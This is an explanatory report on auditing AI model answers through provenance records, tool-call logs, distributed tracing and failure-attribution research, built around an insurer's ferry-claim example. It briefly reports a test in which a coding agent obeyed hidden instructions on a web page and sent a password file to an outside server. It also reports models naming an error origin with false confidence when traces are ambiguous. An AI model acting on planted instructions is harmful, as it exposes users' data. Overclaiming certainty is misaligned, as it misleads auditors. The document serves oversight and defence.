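Suppose the log shows that the drafting model received section 14 of a document called `travel-policy`. The next day, someone at the insurer adds the amendment to section 14 and saves the file under the same name. An auditor who opens the file a week later will see the amendment and may wrongly conclude that the model ignored it. The identifier is no longer evidence of what the model received, because it now leads to a different text.

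W3C's *PROV Model Primer* (2013), an introduction to a web standard for provenance, treats a web page and each of its versions as separate things with their own identifiers. *ContextNest* (2026) points out that basic retrieval has no mechanism for recording which versions of the documents informed an answer, so operators have to add one. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, a list of standard field names for AI systems, recommends recording at least an identifier and a relevance score for each retrieved document, but this minimum does not include a version.

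A content hash is a short code that a program calculates from a text, and it changes if anyone edits the text. *AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) describes a software library that records a hash for each retrieved passage, so an operator can later show exactly which text informed an answer without copying confidential documents into the log. Because nobody can turn a hash back into the text, the insurer also has to keep the old version, which the auditor can check against the hash. Nakrani also assumes that the software recorded events faithfully.

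The record should include hashes of both the document and the passage, because a change in how the system splits documents can alter a passage even if the document doesn't change. Websites may not keep old versions of their pages. For web searches, *Query-Aware Source-Risk Triage for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) recommends archiving the ranked URLs and page contents, along with the search settings, time, locale and hashes. The locale matters because the same search can return different pages in different countries.

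### What to record about a tool call

The insurer's assistant also looks up the customer's policy in a database. If the database returns forty fields and the code passes on only the first twenty, the amendment could disappear there even though the search worked perfectly. For each call, an auditor should ask for:

- the tool's definition and version, as the model received them
- the arguments, and where each value came from
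- the raw result, and any shortened result that the code passed on
- errors and retries, with a separate entry for each attempt
- the permissions in effect
- side effects, meaning anything the call changed outside the AI system

The tool definition is easy to overlook. A model uses the written description in it to choose a tool and fill in the arguments. If the description didn't mention that the database holds amendments, the model had little basis for requesting them. A later edit to the description would hide this from the auditor, just as a later edit to the policy would.

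Knowing where a tool call's arguments came from matters most when outside text could have influenced the call. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on tracing AI agents, notes that a simple log may show that an agent read a web page and later sent an email, but not whether the recipient's address came from the page, the user or the model's reasoning. Microsoft recommends logging the arguments and the permissions in effect so that investigators can distinguish a model's mistake from an attack. Permissions can also explain an incomplete result, because a database may silently omit fields that the account isn't allowed to read.

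OpenTelemetry's list has fields for a tool's definition, arguments and result, but the result field covers only successful calls. The standard advises against recording the optional parts of definitions by default, because they can be large, and it allows operators to shorten the recorded messages. It has no AI fields for retries, permissions or side effects. An operator could therefore follow the standard and still lack half of the items above.

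### When the two ends of a call disagree

The agent's log and the tool server's log can disagree even when both are accurate. Suppose the agent asks the claims system to add a note to the customer's file and gets no reply within ten seconds. The agent's log records a failure, but if the claims system added the note and replied too late, its log records a success. If the agent then retries, the file could contain two identical notes, while the agent's log shows one failure and one success.

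Software between the agent and the server can cause other mismatches. A cache may supply a saved result, so the agent's log shows a call that the server never received. A network library may repeat a request automatically, so the server logs three calls and the agent logs one. The harness may reject a call before sending it, as SWE-agent did in tests by Dai and colleagues.

To match entries in the agent's and server's logs, the auditor needs an identifier that both logs record for each call and each attempt. The agent's log is usually better evidence of what the model received, and the server's of what changed. When the two logs conflict, a third record can help. *Agent libOS* (2026), which describes a system for running AI agents under tight controls, cites AgentSight, a tool that compares a model's traffic with the effects observed at the operating-system level.

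### Stored memories and summaries

Some assistants save memories for use in later conversations. Many also replace the earlier part of a conversation with a summary when it gets too long, a step developers call compaction. In both cases the model may read a shortened account instead of the original text.

For example, the employee might mention early on that the customer renewed in March, after the amendment took effect. If the summary includes only the fact that the customer has a travel policy, the drafting model could wrongly apply the old terms even with the amendment in its input. An auditor who saw only that input would not know the employee had mentioned the renewal date. The operator should therefore keep the original messages and the summary, and record which model and instructions produced the summary and when it replaced the messages.

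Wang and colleagues want similar information recorded for every memory, including its source, author, time of writing and later changes. The record should also distinguish what the user said from what a model inferred. When the system retrieves a memory, the log should include the query and whether the memory was still valid. All the memory systems they reviewed allow at least some tracing of how memories are written and retrieved, but none fully handles conflicting memories.

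Overwriting a memory or summary creates the same problem as overwriting a policy document, so each version needs its own identifier and hash. Microsoft recommends keeping logs linked for as long as the system's memory lasts. Otherwise, an auditor examining an answer from November may not be able to find the June conversation it relied on.

### One answer as a PROV graph

To trace a sentence in the answer to a document, the auditor has to connect all these records. PROV, a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard, provides a common vocabulary for the connections. W3C's *PROV-DM* defines an entity as a thing, such as a document, passage or draft. An activity is something that happens over a period of time, such as a search. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity and can be a person, organisation or piece of software.

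The relation `used` links an activity to an entity it drew on, and `wasGeneratedBy` links an entity to the activity that produced it. `wasDerivedFrom` links an entity to an earlier one that affected it. Here is one version of the ferry answer, in which the drafting model received only the old exclusion clause:

```
answer
└─ wasGeneratedBy: editing
   └─ used: draft
      └─ wasGeneratedBy: drafting  (agent: the insurer's assistant)
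         └─ used: assembled input
            └─ wasGeneratedBy: assembly
               ├─ used: employee's question
               ├─ used: customer's policy record
               └─ used: clause 14
                  └─ wasDerivedFrom: travel policy, version 3
```

The auditor can trace the answer back through each step to the texts that step used. The amendment is not in the graph. If the records are complete, the drafting model never received it, and the auditor can return to the retrieval log to find out where it was left out.

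### "Was in the input" and "influenced the output"

The graph has no derivation link from the answer to clause 14, although the clause was in the drafting model's input. According to W3C, a derivation link means that the earlier entity affected the later one in some way. An activity must have used the earlier entity and generated the later one, but that alone doesn't establish derivation. In W3C's example, an artist mixes some paint while making a picture but never applies it to the canvas. The artist used the paint, but most people wouldn't say that the picture derived from it.

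PROV does not specify how to establish the influence. Software that added a derivation link for every passage in the input would often be wrong. In another of Naveed and colleagues' invented examples, a chatbot correctly explains what "GDPR" stands for, although the search did not return the section that defines it. The model answered from its training data, so a link to the passages it received would credit the wrong source.

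Wang and colleagues distinguish four easily confused claims about a passage. A step *used* the passage if the software supplied it. The answer *derives* from the passage if the model copied, summarised or otherwise transformed its content. A step *depends* on the passage if the step would have gone differently without it. The passage *supports* a claim if it gives good reason to believe that claim. For example, clause 14 might have led the model to deny cover, but it did not support the denial because the amendment had replaced it.

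An ordinary log directly shows only use. Establishing dependence usually takes a rerun, and establishing support requires a judgement about the two texts. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend spending money on the ability to replay steps and on a consistent procedure for judging support, rather than on more detailed logs.

### Extending PROV to AI agents

W3C published PROV years before today's AI agents existed, and it has no specific terms for prompts or model calls. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) adds them. It represents each call to an AI model as an activity that uses a prompt and a particular model, with its settings, and generates a response. It also links the call to the tool that relied on it, and the response to the AI agent responsible.

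They tried it on a workflow that imitates a metal 3D printer, where a language model chooses the settings for each layer partly based on its earlier choices. If the choice for layer 2 looks wrong, an engineer can trace it back to the prompt, the simulation results and the sensor data, or forward to later layers. A preliminary evaluation showed that the graph could answer such queries. The forward search finds the layers that a bad choice could have affected, but does not test whether it changed them. The first implementation also recorded only the AI agent's name and identifier, although the data model has room for version information.

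*NovaFabric* (2026) maps the model and tool calls in an agent's run onto PROV relations and makes changes to the records detectable. *Agent libOS* links model calls to tools, human decisions and their effects, separately lists what went into each model's input, and flags missing evidence. It explicitly does not treat these links as proof of causation.

Wang and colleagues would also label each link to show whether the software logged it during the run, a person or model inferred it afterwards, or the AI agent declared it, as when it cites a source. They consider declared links the weakest. Without the label, a citation the drafting model made up could look the same in the graph as a link a reviewer had checked.

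## Joining the records into one trace

The search index, the database and the models behind the ferry answer may each write their own log, often on different machines. If hundreds of employees asked questions in the same minute, the auditor has to pick out the entries that belong to one question. Distributed tracing makes this possible by giving each request an identifier, which every component includes in its records and passes to any component it calls.

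### How software builds a trace

When the employee's question arrives, the assistant's software generates a random trace identifier and opens the first span, called the root span. Every span has its own identifier, and every span except the root also stores the identifier of the span that started it, called its parent link. Within one program, a tracing library can keep these identifiers in memory. When the program calls another service over a network, it has to send them with the call.

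W3C's *Trace Context* (2021) standardises how to do this for web requests. The caller adds a header called `traceparent`, for example:

```
traceparent: 00-4bf92f3577b34da6a3ce929d0e0e4736-00f067aa0ba902b7-01
```

The first two characters give the version of the format. The next 32 are the trace identifier, and the 16 after that identify the caller's span. The last two hold flags. The standard defines only one flag, which indicates that the caller may have recorded its part of the trace. The receiving service opens a span with the same trace identifier and stores the caller's span as its parent. If it calls a third service, it sends the same trace identifier with its own span identifier. A second header, `tracestate`, can carry data specific to each tracing product, so services that use different products can take part in one trace.

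Each service sends its finished spans to a store, which groups them by trace identifier and uses the parent links to arrange them in a tree. Here is a simplified trace of the ferry request, with invented times in milliseconds and shortened identifiers:

```
span  parent  operation                           start    end
01    -       invoke_workflow ferry-assistant         0  4,200
02    01      ├─ retrieval policy-index              40    330
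03    01      ├─ execute_tool get_policy            350    850
04    03      │  └─ database server: get_policy     400    800
05    01      ├─ chat small-model   (drafting)      870  2,900
06    01      └─ chat editor-model  (editing)     2,920  4,180
```

The database's own server wrote span 04. It appears under span 03 only because the assistant sent the identifiers with its call.

A parent link records that one operation started another, but not where data went. Spans 02 and 05 have the same parent, but the tree doesn't show whether the passages from the search reached the drafting model. To find out, the auditor has to compare those passages with the model's assembled input.

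### OpenTelemetry's fields for generative AI

Two teams can build valid traces and still name the same field differently. For example, one might store the model's name as `model` and the other as `llm_model_name`. OpenTelemetry therefore publishes conventions for what AI spans should contain. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* covers model calls, retrieval and tool execution, and its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* adds spans for creating and invoking an agent.

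The span for a model call can include the requested and served models, the sampling settings, the number of tokens and why the model stopped. The served model is only a recommended field, so a log can omit it and still follow the conventions. The required provider field can also mislead an auditor, because many services accept requests in OpenAI's format and tracing software may label such a call "openai" even when another company hosts the model. OpenTelemetry suggests using the model names and the server's address to identify the system that answered.

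By default, the spans contain no message text. Instructions, inputs and outputs are opt-in because they can be large and may include personal data. A search's query and results are also opt-in, as are a tool's arguments and result. With the default settings, the insurer could have all six spans of the ferry request, and the auditor would know that a search took 290 milliseconds but not whether it found the amendment.

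An operator that wants to keep the text can put it on the span, or store it elsewhere and put a reference on the span. OpenTelemetry recommends separate storage for production systems with sensitive data or a lot of traffic, because the operator can then restrict access to the text without restricting the traces. In April 2026, OpenTelemetry's page still had a "TODO" in place of a common format for these references, so an auditor may need the operator's help to match a span to its text.

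OpenTelemetry's list has no field for which models a router considered, how it scored them or why it chose one. An operator could use the field for an evaluator's score of an answer to record a cascade's score of a rejected draft. But a router that predicts quality in advance has no answer to score. Schmalbach's route receipts also leave out candidates and scores, so an auditor has to look for them in fields that a vendor or the operator has added.

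Gateways, which pass requests from many applications to model providers, add such fields. TrueFoundry, which sells one, records load balancing, safety checks, budgets and rate limits under its own field names because the conventions have no equivalent. Another gateway, agentgateway, can record the name of the routing rule a request matched and the number of each retry. If the insurer runs its own router, its developers can attach the scores and the threshold to a span in the same way.

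### Whether the conventions are stable

OpenTelemetry has not finalised these conventions. In April 2026 its pages marked every AI-specific field as "Development", meaning it may still change. Only general fields, such as error type and server address, were stable. Yet in August the *OpenTelemetry GenAI semantic conventions practical guide*, from the monitoring vendor OpenObserve, described the core fields for model calls as "Stable / Release Candidate". Its examples included the requested model, which the official page had marked as "Development".

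In June the project moved the conventions to their own repository so that they could develop on a separate schedule. Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that, as of 21 August, the new repository still labelled them "Development" and had no official release. The old page now holds only a notice, OpenTelemetry's *Moved*, that the page is no longer maintained. An auditor who consults an old copy may therefore be using an outdated list of fields.

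The changes affect audits because one system can contain records that follow different versions. Greptime's *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools* lists what changed in each. Version 1.37 renamed the provider field from `gen_ai.system` to `gen_ai.provider.name` and changed how spans store messages. Version 1.40 introduced the retrieval span. Tracing libraries that follow version 1.36 or earlier are supposed to keep using the old names unless the operator opts in to the new ones. If the insurer's search service uses a newer library than its drafting service, a query for the new provider field will miss the drafting model's calls. The auditor should ask for the version of each library and search for both provider field names.

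### OpenInference and four monitoring products

OpenInference is an alternative set of conventions from Arize AI, a monitoring software company. It uses OpenTelemetry's traces but has its own field names and kinds of span. Its most useful addition for the ferry case is a separate span for reranking, with fields for the documents before and after. If the reranker moved the amendment from fifth place to ninth, an auditor could see the drop by comparing the two lists. OpenTelemetry's standard operations include retrieval but not reranking.

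OpenInference's libraries also record message text unless the operator hides it, while OpenTelemetry's record it only if the operator opts in. The auditor is therefore more likely to find the assembled input in an OpenInference trace, but the insurer is also more likely to have stored customers' personal data unintentionally. OpenInference has traditionally used one main field for the model's name, so it may be less clear whether a record refers to the model requested or the one that handled the call.

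Monitoring products store and display these records, but their terms differ. LangSmith calls an operation a run and stores each run's inputs and outputs. It groups runs into traces, and the traces of a conversation into threads. Langfuse calls operations observations and has a type of observation for model calls, the generation. A generation can link to the version of the prompt template that the application used, which would help an auditor check whether someone had edited the drafting instructions. Arize Phoenix receives traces in OpenTelemetry's format and uses OpenInference's fields, including those for retrieved documents.

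Datadog monitors web services and databases as well as AI systems, so it can connect an AI trace to the record of a slow database query or a failed server. According to Greptime, it was one of the first commercial platforms to support the newer OpenTelemetry conventions directly.

An auditor can't assume that a tracing product recorded everything it can record. The insurer may have connected Langfuse to the drafting model but not to the search service, and the trace would then have no retrieval step.

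### Capturing data in the application, at a gateway or in the operating system

Most traces come from code inside the application. A library can record calls to a model provider automatically, and developers add spans for their own steps. Recording from inside is usually the only way to capture why the code discarded a passage, since that decision happens in the program's memory. But the trace omits any step that nobody thought to record. The application also produces the evidence about its own behavior, as did the harnesses that Dai and colleagues tested.

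A gateway records every model call that passes through it, in the same format for every application. It can also record fallbacks. In an example from TrueFoundry, Anthropic returned an error after 505 milliseconds, the gateway switched to Azure OpenAI, and the user got a response after 2,398 milliseconds. The application's own log might contain only one slow call.

The gateway also receives the assembled input, so its log can show whether the amendment was there. If the amendment was missing, the log can't show why, because the search and the cutoff happened earlier. The log also omits tools that run inside the application and calls that a developer sends straight to a provider. When messages exceed a size limit, TrueFoundry replaces them with a marker in the OpenTelemetry fields. TrueFoundry's own fields may still contain the full text, because the OpenTelemetry format takes slightly more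 space.

A third approach records what the computer does, without changing the application. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses eBPF, which runs small, checked programs inside the operating system's core. One of these programs attaches to the encryption library and copies messages to the model before encryption and messages from the model after decryption. Another records the programs the agent starts, the files it opens and the network connections it makes.

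The software connects these two streams in three ways. It records which program started which, so that it can trace a command back to the agent even through several intermediate programs. It looks for actions within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a model's response. It also checks whether a filename, web address or command in the response reappears in the action.

In one test, a coding agent read a web page with hidden instructions and sent the computer's password file to an outside server. AgentSight recorded the whole sequence and merged 521 events into 37. A log inside the application might have shown only that a script ran successfully. Zheng and colleagues also found that the recording slowed Claude Code by an average of 2.9% on three programming tasks, each run three times. Individual figures ranged from 0.4% to 4.9%.

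They describe the links as causal, which is too strong because none of the three methods tests whether an action would have happened without the response before it. The family tree is good evidence of which program started another, but an action shortly after a response could be a coincidence, especially if several agents are working at once. Operating-system records also miss decisions that stay in memory, such as removing a passage, and everything that happens on a provider's computers.

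An auditor can check one source against another. If the gateway recorded five model calls for the ferry request and the application's trace has four, the trace is missing a record. If both have four, a call could still have bypassed both, and the operating system's record of network connections might reveal it.

### Where traces break

If a span is lost before it reaches the store, its child spans still refer to it, so the auditor can tell that something is missing. A lost identifier is harder to notice. If the assistant's code calls the database without sending the `traceparent` header, the database would generate a new trace identifier and open its own root span, leaving two traces that both look complete. Middleware between two services is a smaller risk because, as Dynatrace explains, it has to forward this standard header, as do tracing tools. W3C also instructs a service to start a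 new trace if it can't read the header's version.

Queues and background jobs are also among the places where tracing tends to break, according to OpenObserve. Suppose the assistant puts its draft in a queue and a separate program edits it a minute later. No web request carries the header to that program, so the developers have to store the identifiers in the queued message. If the program edits twenty drafts in a batch, its span has twenty origins but can have only one parent. For such cases, OpenTelemetry lets developers add links from the span to the other traces.

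Tools run by another organisation produce their own traces. Many agents reach these tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools and data. Greptime explains that the agent and the tool's server used to produce two unconnected traces. OpenTelemetry's conventions for MCP now specify how to pass the identifiers between them, so the server's span can appear under the agent's if both sides support the conventions. The insurer may still get only its own half of the trace, because the other organisation can keep its spans in its own store.

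The same is true of a model provider. In the insurer's trace, a model call is one span, even if the provider's router, safety classifier and web search all ran during it. If the provider hosts an agent, a single span might cover an entire run with dozens of model calls. The standard header is designed to let a provider link its records of a request to its customer's, but using it does not oblige the provider to share those records.

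When the trace identifier is lost, other identifiers can sometimes reconnect the records. OpenTelemetry has fields for the provider's response identifier, the tool call and the conversation. MCP spans can include a session and request number. The insurer could give the provider a response identifier and ask about that call. Matching by time and content is a last resort, because two employees may ask nearly the same question at the same time.

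Clocks on different machines also differ. Suppose the database's clock is three seconds fast, so span 04 appears to run from 3,400 to 3,800 milliseconds. The drafting model finished the draft at 2,900 milliseconds, so an auditor who sorted the spans by time would conclude that the model never received the policy record.

The parent link helps to correct this. Let the assistant's span for the call run from $t_1$ to $t_4$ on its own clock, and the database's span from $t_2$ to $t_3$ on the database's clock. Let $\theta$ be how far the database's clock is ahead. If the assistant waited for the reply, the database must have done its work during the call, so $t_1 \le t_2 - \theta$ and $t_3 - \theta \le t_4$. Rearranging gives

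$$t_3 - t_4 \le \theta \le t_2 - t_1.$$

With the ferry figures, $\theta$ lies between $3{,}800 - 850 = 2{,}950$ and $3{,}400 - 350 = 3{,}050$ milliseconds. The auditor can subtract about three seconds to put the span in its correct place. This doesn't work if the assistant's call timed out, because the database may have finished after the call ended.

### Sampling

Many operators store only some of their traces to save money. This is a poor practice for auditing answers, because a request can finish quickly and without an error but still return a wrong answer. OpenTelemetry's *Sampling* advises that operators don't need every trace if most requests finish quickly and without errors. That advice is sensible for monitoring speed, because successful requests look much alike.

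Suppose the insurer keeps every trace with an error and 10% of the rest. The ferry answer raised no error, so there is a 90% chance that its trace was not kept. If the same fault affected $n$ requests without raising an error, the chance that none of their traces were kept is $0.9^n$. The fault would have to produce 29 wrong answers for the insurer to have at least a 95% chance of keeping one of their traces, and that trace might not be for the answer that someone complained about.

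Tail sampling, which waits until a request finishes before deciding whether to keep its trace, doesn't solve this. The operator can keep all the slow or failed requests, but the ferry request was neither. A rule that kept low-scoring answers would help only if an automatic evaluator detected the mistake.

Sampling does more damage when each component decides separately. If each of the six spans in the ferry trace has an independent 10% chance of being kept, the chance of a complete trace is

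$$0.1^6 = 0.000001,$$

or one in a million. The chance that nothing survives is $0.9^6$, about 53%. The other 47% of requests leave fragments, such as a search with no draft. If the components coordinate, 10% of requests leave a complete trace and the rest leave none. Both methods store an average of 0.6 spans per request, so the fragments don't even save space.

Services commonly coordinate which traces to record in one of two ways. The first service can decide and the others follow, which OpenSearch's *Sampling Strategies* recommends for most systems. Alternatively, each service can treat the trace identifier as a random number and apply the same rule to it, so that they all reach the same decision, as Honeycomb describes. Neither is guaranteed to work across organisations. W3C treats the header's sampling flag as a recommendation because a caller might have a bug or abuse the flag, or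 the receiving service might be too busy to record everything.

The gap is often avoidable. OpenTelemetry's libraries keep every trace by default, but Uptrace's *OpenTelemetry Sampling* recommends that most applications start by sampling a fixed share, 10% in its example. MLflow's *Sampling Strategies for Distributed Systems Observability* advises against sampling calls to language models and agents. MLflow's advice is better for an assistant whose answers affect insurance claims, since nobody knows at the time which answers will lead to a complaint.

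An insurer that can't afford to keep every trace can still keep the messages to and from its models. OpenTelemetry lets developers add a hook, their own code that the tracing library runs for each model call, to save the instructions, input and output. The library is supposed to run the hook even when sampling will drop the request's trace. The hook also receives the span, so it can store the trace identifier with the text. The auditor could then check whether the amendment was in the drafting model's input, but would have no record of the search that should have found it.

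## How much a trace must contain to show where an error began

A trace with all its spans can still have too little detail to show which step made the ferry answer wrong. Researchers use the term "failure attribution" for finding the responsible component and step. They have tested how well language models can do this by reading logs, without rerunning the system. In a few studies, they also hid parts of the logs to find out which parts mattered.

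### Attribution by reading logs

Much of this work began with Who&When, a 2025 collection of failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems, in which several language models with different roles share a task. Annotators marked the agent responsible for each failure and the decisive step, the earliest step whose correction would have made the run succeed. The best method at the time found the exact step in about 14% of runs. Identifying the agent is easier because one agent may act many times in a run, and methods did much better at it.

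Newer models are better at finding the failing step. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) simply gave five recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic the logs and asked for the failing step. The models found it in 43% to 52% of the short runs, which average nine steps, and in 25% to 39% of the long ones. The scores on long runs are all multiples of 1/28, which suggests that the test set had only 28 long runs, so one run would change a score by about 3.6 percentage points.

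Organising the log before a model judges it also helps. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) has a model link each step to the earlier content it used, then trace how a suspected error spread. Depending on the model, it found the exact step where the error began in 49% to 53% of all 184 Who&When runs. With the same candidate steps but without the links showing how errors spread, one model's accuracy fell from 52.7% to 40.2%. The parent links in an ordinary trace don't show how errors spread.

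Errors are still hard to locate in long runs. The same method found only 17.2% of the decisive steps in the longest Who&When runs, which have 33 to 130 steps. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) tested its method on 1,140 even longer runs from the LongRCA collection, which average 156 steps. It found the exact step in 22% to 24% of them, and its answers were off by about 35 steps on average. The ferry request has only six spans, so the results on short runs are a better guide to it.

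### Planted errors are easier to find

Labeling failures by hand takes a long time. *Who&When Pro* (2026) instead uses software to replay the beginning of a successful run exactly and then inject an error, so the error's location is known in advance. This produced 12,326 failed runs, including some with images and video.

Some methods now score above 90% on the text runs in this collection. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reached 91.4% by training a small network on a language model's internal activity. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) reached 90.9% with a much simpler program that ranks steps by the words and word fragments in them. But both did far worse on natural failures, which nobody had planted. The table gives the share of runs in which each method found the exact step. TraceElephant, described in the next part of this section, is a collection of natural failures.

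| Method | Who&When | Who&When Pro | Other collections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | 49–53% | 76–80% | – |
| Luo and colleagues | 45–47% | – | 22–24% (LongRCA) |
| Jin and colleagues | 45% on short runs, 33% on long | 91% | 27–36% (TraceElephant) |
| Duan and colleagues | 37% on short runs | 91% | 27% (TraceElephant) |

The rows are not strictly comparable. For example, Luo and colleagues gave the model the correct answer to each Who&When task, and the other groups used different models and subsets. Training also explains part of the gap between planted and natural failures, since Jin and colleagues trained on planted errors from the same collection as the planted test errors, but did not train on TraceElephant.

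Still, planted errors seem to leave marks that natural ones don't. When Duan and colleagues masked the content words, their program still found 86.75% of the planted errors, so it can't have relied on understanding what went wrong. The planted runs are also short, about six records each, so a program that always chose the last record would be right about 49% of the time, compared with 2% on TraceElephant.

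The marks may also be specific to the systems that produced the runs. Duan and colleagues tested their program on agent frameworks left out of its training. Its overall accuracy fell to 49%, no better than always choosing the last record, though it beat that rule when each framework counted equally. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) excluded single-agent runs because methods already score highly on them. If a vendor advertises 90% accuracy at finding root causes, an auditor should ask whether somebody planted the errors in the test runs.

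A model's low score also does not prove that the log lacks the evidence. Zheng and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to identify the failing step from the internal activity of small open models as they read a log. One model with seven billion parameters named the right step in at most 14% of the short runs, but a probe identified it in 48%. The probe learned from labelled runs, so it may have picked up patterns specific to that collection. Even so, the model clearly did not use all the information available to it when it answered. To find out what a log has to contain, researchers need to keep the runs the same and change only what the log records.

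### Inputs as well as outputs

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, did this with natural failures. They point out that Who&When's logs record what each agent wrote but not what it received. By their count, at least 21% of its failures cannot be reliably attributed from those logs.

Their own collection, TraceElephant, contains 220 failures from three systems:

- Captain-Agent, which assembles a new team of agents for each task
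- Magentic-One, in which an orchestrator directs a fixed team
- SWE-agent, a single agent that writes code

For each step, TraceElephant has the full input, the output and any tool logs. It also has metadata about the whole run, including the task, the agents' prompts and tools, and the system's design.

The researchers then hid parts of this record from two methods, a model that read the whole trace at once and an agent that chose which parts to look up. The table shows how often each method found the exact step where the error began.

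| Record available | Model reading everything at once | Agent looking up parts |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 28% | 30% |
| No metadata | 21% | 23% |
| No step inputs | 18% | 19% |
| Neither | 16% | 17% |

The largest improvement reported in the paper, 76%, is relative. The full record raised accuracy at locating the error from 17% to 30%, or 13 percentage points. With the same method, accuracy at naming the responsible agent rose less, from 54% to 66%, since a reader can often guess who was at fault from the agents' roles.

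It makes sense that the inputs matter most, since a draft that denies cover doesn't show whether the model received the amendment. But even with everything available, both methods missed at least 70% of the decisive steps. Early errors were especially hard to find. In Magentic-One's runs, accuracy was 8% for errors in the first third of the run and 52% for those in the last third, perhaps because the effects of an early mistake take time to appear. The agent's accuracy also fell from 30% to 26% when it wasn't given the correct answer. The ferry auditor knows the correct answer, because the amendment clearly covers the customer.

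Some later work on TraceElephant has not used the inputs. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) discards them so that the traces have the same form as Who&When's. Duan and colleagues used only outputs and tool results, and kept at most 800 characters of each record. Their 27% result therefore does not measure what a reader could do with a full trace.

### Who decides which step was decisive

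Annotators don't always agree on where a natural failure began. Chen and colleagues measured agreement between their experts with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Alpha was 0.72 for the responsible agent and 0.64 for the step. The experts then discussed the uncertain cases and settled on one label for each. Some answers scored as errors on this benchmark may therefore be ones that a reasonable expert would have given.

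The labels also depend on a rule about responsibility. Suppose one agent invents a fact and a later fact-checking agent misses it. Under TraceElephant's rule, the checker's step is decisive, because the run could have recovered until then. In the insurer's case, the decisive step could be the editing model's failure to check the draft against the current policy, even if the search had lost the amendment.

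An auditor usually also wants to find the origin step, the step that introduced the error. If the search lost the amendment, the search is the origin step, whether or not the editor should have noticed. The insurer would need to know both steps, since it might fix the search and add a better check. The auditor should state in the report which of the two steps is being named.

### A planted fault and six views of the same run

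When a failure occurs naturally, researchers can hide parts of the trace but can't be certain where the error began. In *TelemetrySuffBench*, Zhu and Pu (2026) planted faults so that they knew the exact origin, then showed five models different versions of the same trace.

In each run, a chain of components has to update one record, such as a ticket or an order, and check the result. The components refer to records by labels, and a registry lists which record each label stands for. The fault develops in five stages:

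1. An early component chooses the label of the wrong record. The label is valid, so nothing fails.
2. Other steps follow, and the label has no effect yet.
3. A later component looks up the label and gets the wrong record.
4. A tool updates that record successfully.
5. A final check compares the result with the task and reports a failure.

Similarly, a planning step at the insurer might choose the label for last year's travel policy, and the assistant would open the wrong document several steps later without any error message.

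The main set contains 216 faulty runs and 96 clean ones. Nine components, including planning, retrieval, memory and the tool call, each originate 24 of the faults. The faulty runs come in pairs. Both runs in a pair have the same task, wrong record and final failure, but a different component chose the wrong label in each.

Zhu and Pu made six views of each run. One was the full trace. Another kept the trace's structure but blanked out the content, a third kept metadata such as tool names and arguments, and a fourth kept only the types, order, status and links of the events. The last two kept fields that fit directly into OpenTelemetry's and OpenInference's conventions. Because all six views come from the same run, any difference in a model's accuracy comes from the view it received.

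With the full trace, the models detected nearly every failure. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 found the origin step in 97.2% of the faulty runs, GPT-5.5 in 90.3%, DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 84.7% and Qwen 3.7 Max in 33.8%.

With the metadata view and the two standards-based views, the models still detected failures almost perfectly, with F1 scores (which combine missed failures and false alarms) between 99.5% and 100%. But no model found the origin step in more than one of 216 faulty runs.

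In these three views, 98% to 99% of the incorrect answers named the step that updated the wrong record. An auditor who accepted such an answer would blame a tool that had correctly carried out an instruction from an earlier step.

### The seven groups of fields

In a second experiment, on 144 of the faulty runs, Zhu and Pu sorted the trace's fields into seven groups and removed one group at a time. With all seven groups present, the five models found the error's origin in 40% to 100% of these runs.

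| Group | What it contains | Origin found without it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Name, role and type of the component; tool name | Tested in a smaller trace, described below |
| Decision content | The label that a component chose | 0% |
| Provenance | The registry of labels; retrieved documents | 9–66% |
| Relations | Parent and dependency links; sources of memories | 56–100% |
| Tools and state | Inputs, outputs, tool arguments and results, memory operations | 81–100% |
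| Checks | Expected and actual record | 40–99% |
| Final status | Success or error, and the error message | 41–100% |

The result for decision content was the same for every model, kind of task and component. Without provenance, the trace showed which label a component had chosen but not which record the label stood for, and accuracy fell by 19 to 80 percentage points.

Zhu and Pu compared two much smaller traces to test whether identifying the components helps. When the trace contained only decision content, provenance and checks, the models found 6% to 62% of the error origins. When it also identified the components, they found 86% to 100%. The weakest model did far better with these four groups of information than with all seven.

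More data can make a model less accurate. When Zhu and Pu removed the tools and state group from the trace, four of the five models did as well as before or better at finding the error's origin. Zhu and Pu suggest that extra detail about later steps can draw a model's attention away from the origin. Every model scored zero when the trace contained only tools and state, checks and final status.

### When two origins leave the same record

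Some of these failures were unavoidable. Let $r(\tau)$ be the record of a run $\tau$, and $o(\tau)$ its origin step. Suppose two runs $a$ and $b$ satisfy

$$r(a) = r(b), \qquad o(a) \neq o(b).$$

If two possible origins of an error would leave the same trace, someone who reads only the trace can't tell which one occurred. If $k$ equally likely origins would all leave the same trace, the best possible accuracy in identifying the origin is $1/k$. A better model can't improve on this, because the trace doesn't contain the information needed to distinguish them.

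Zhu and Pu used this to test whether models would admit that they couldn't tell where an error began. They took 72 pairs of faulty runs and removed enough fields to make the two traces in each pair identical. They told the models to answer "insufficient evidence" when a trace didn't determine a single origin.

When the trace was sparse, no model named a source for the error. When the trace was as detailed as it could be while still ambiguous, Claude Opus 5 named one in 12.5% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.4% and GPT-5.5 in 87.5%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max named one every time. A detailed trace seems to make models more confident even if the details are irrelevant to where the error began.

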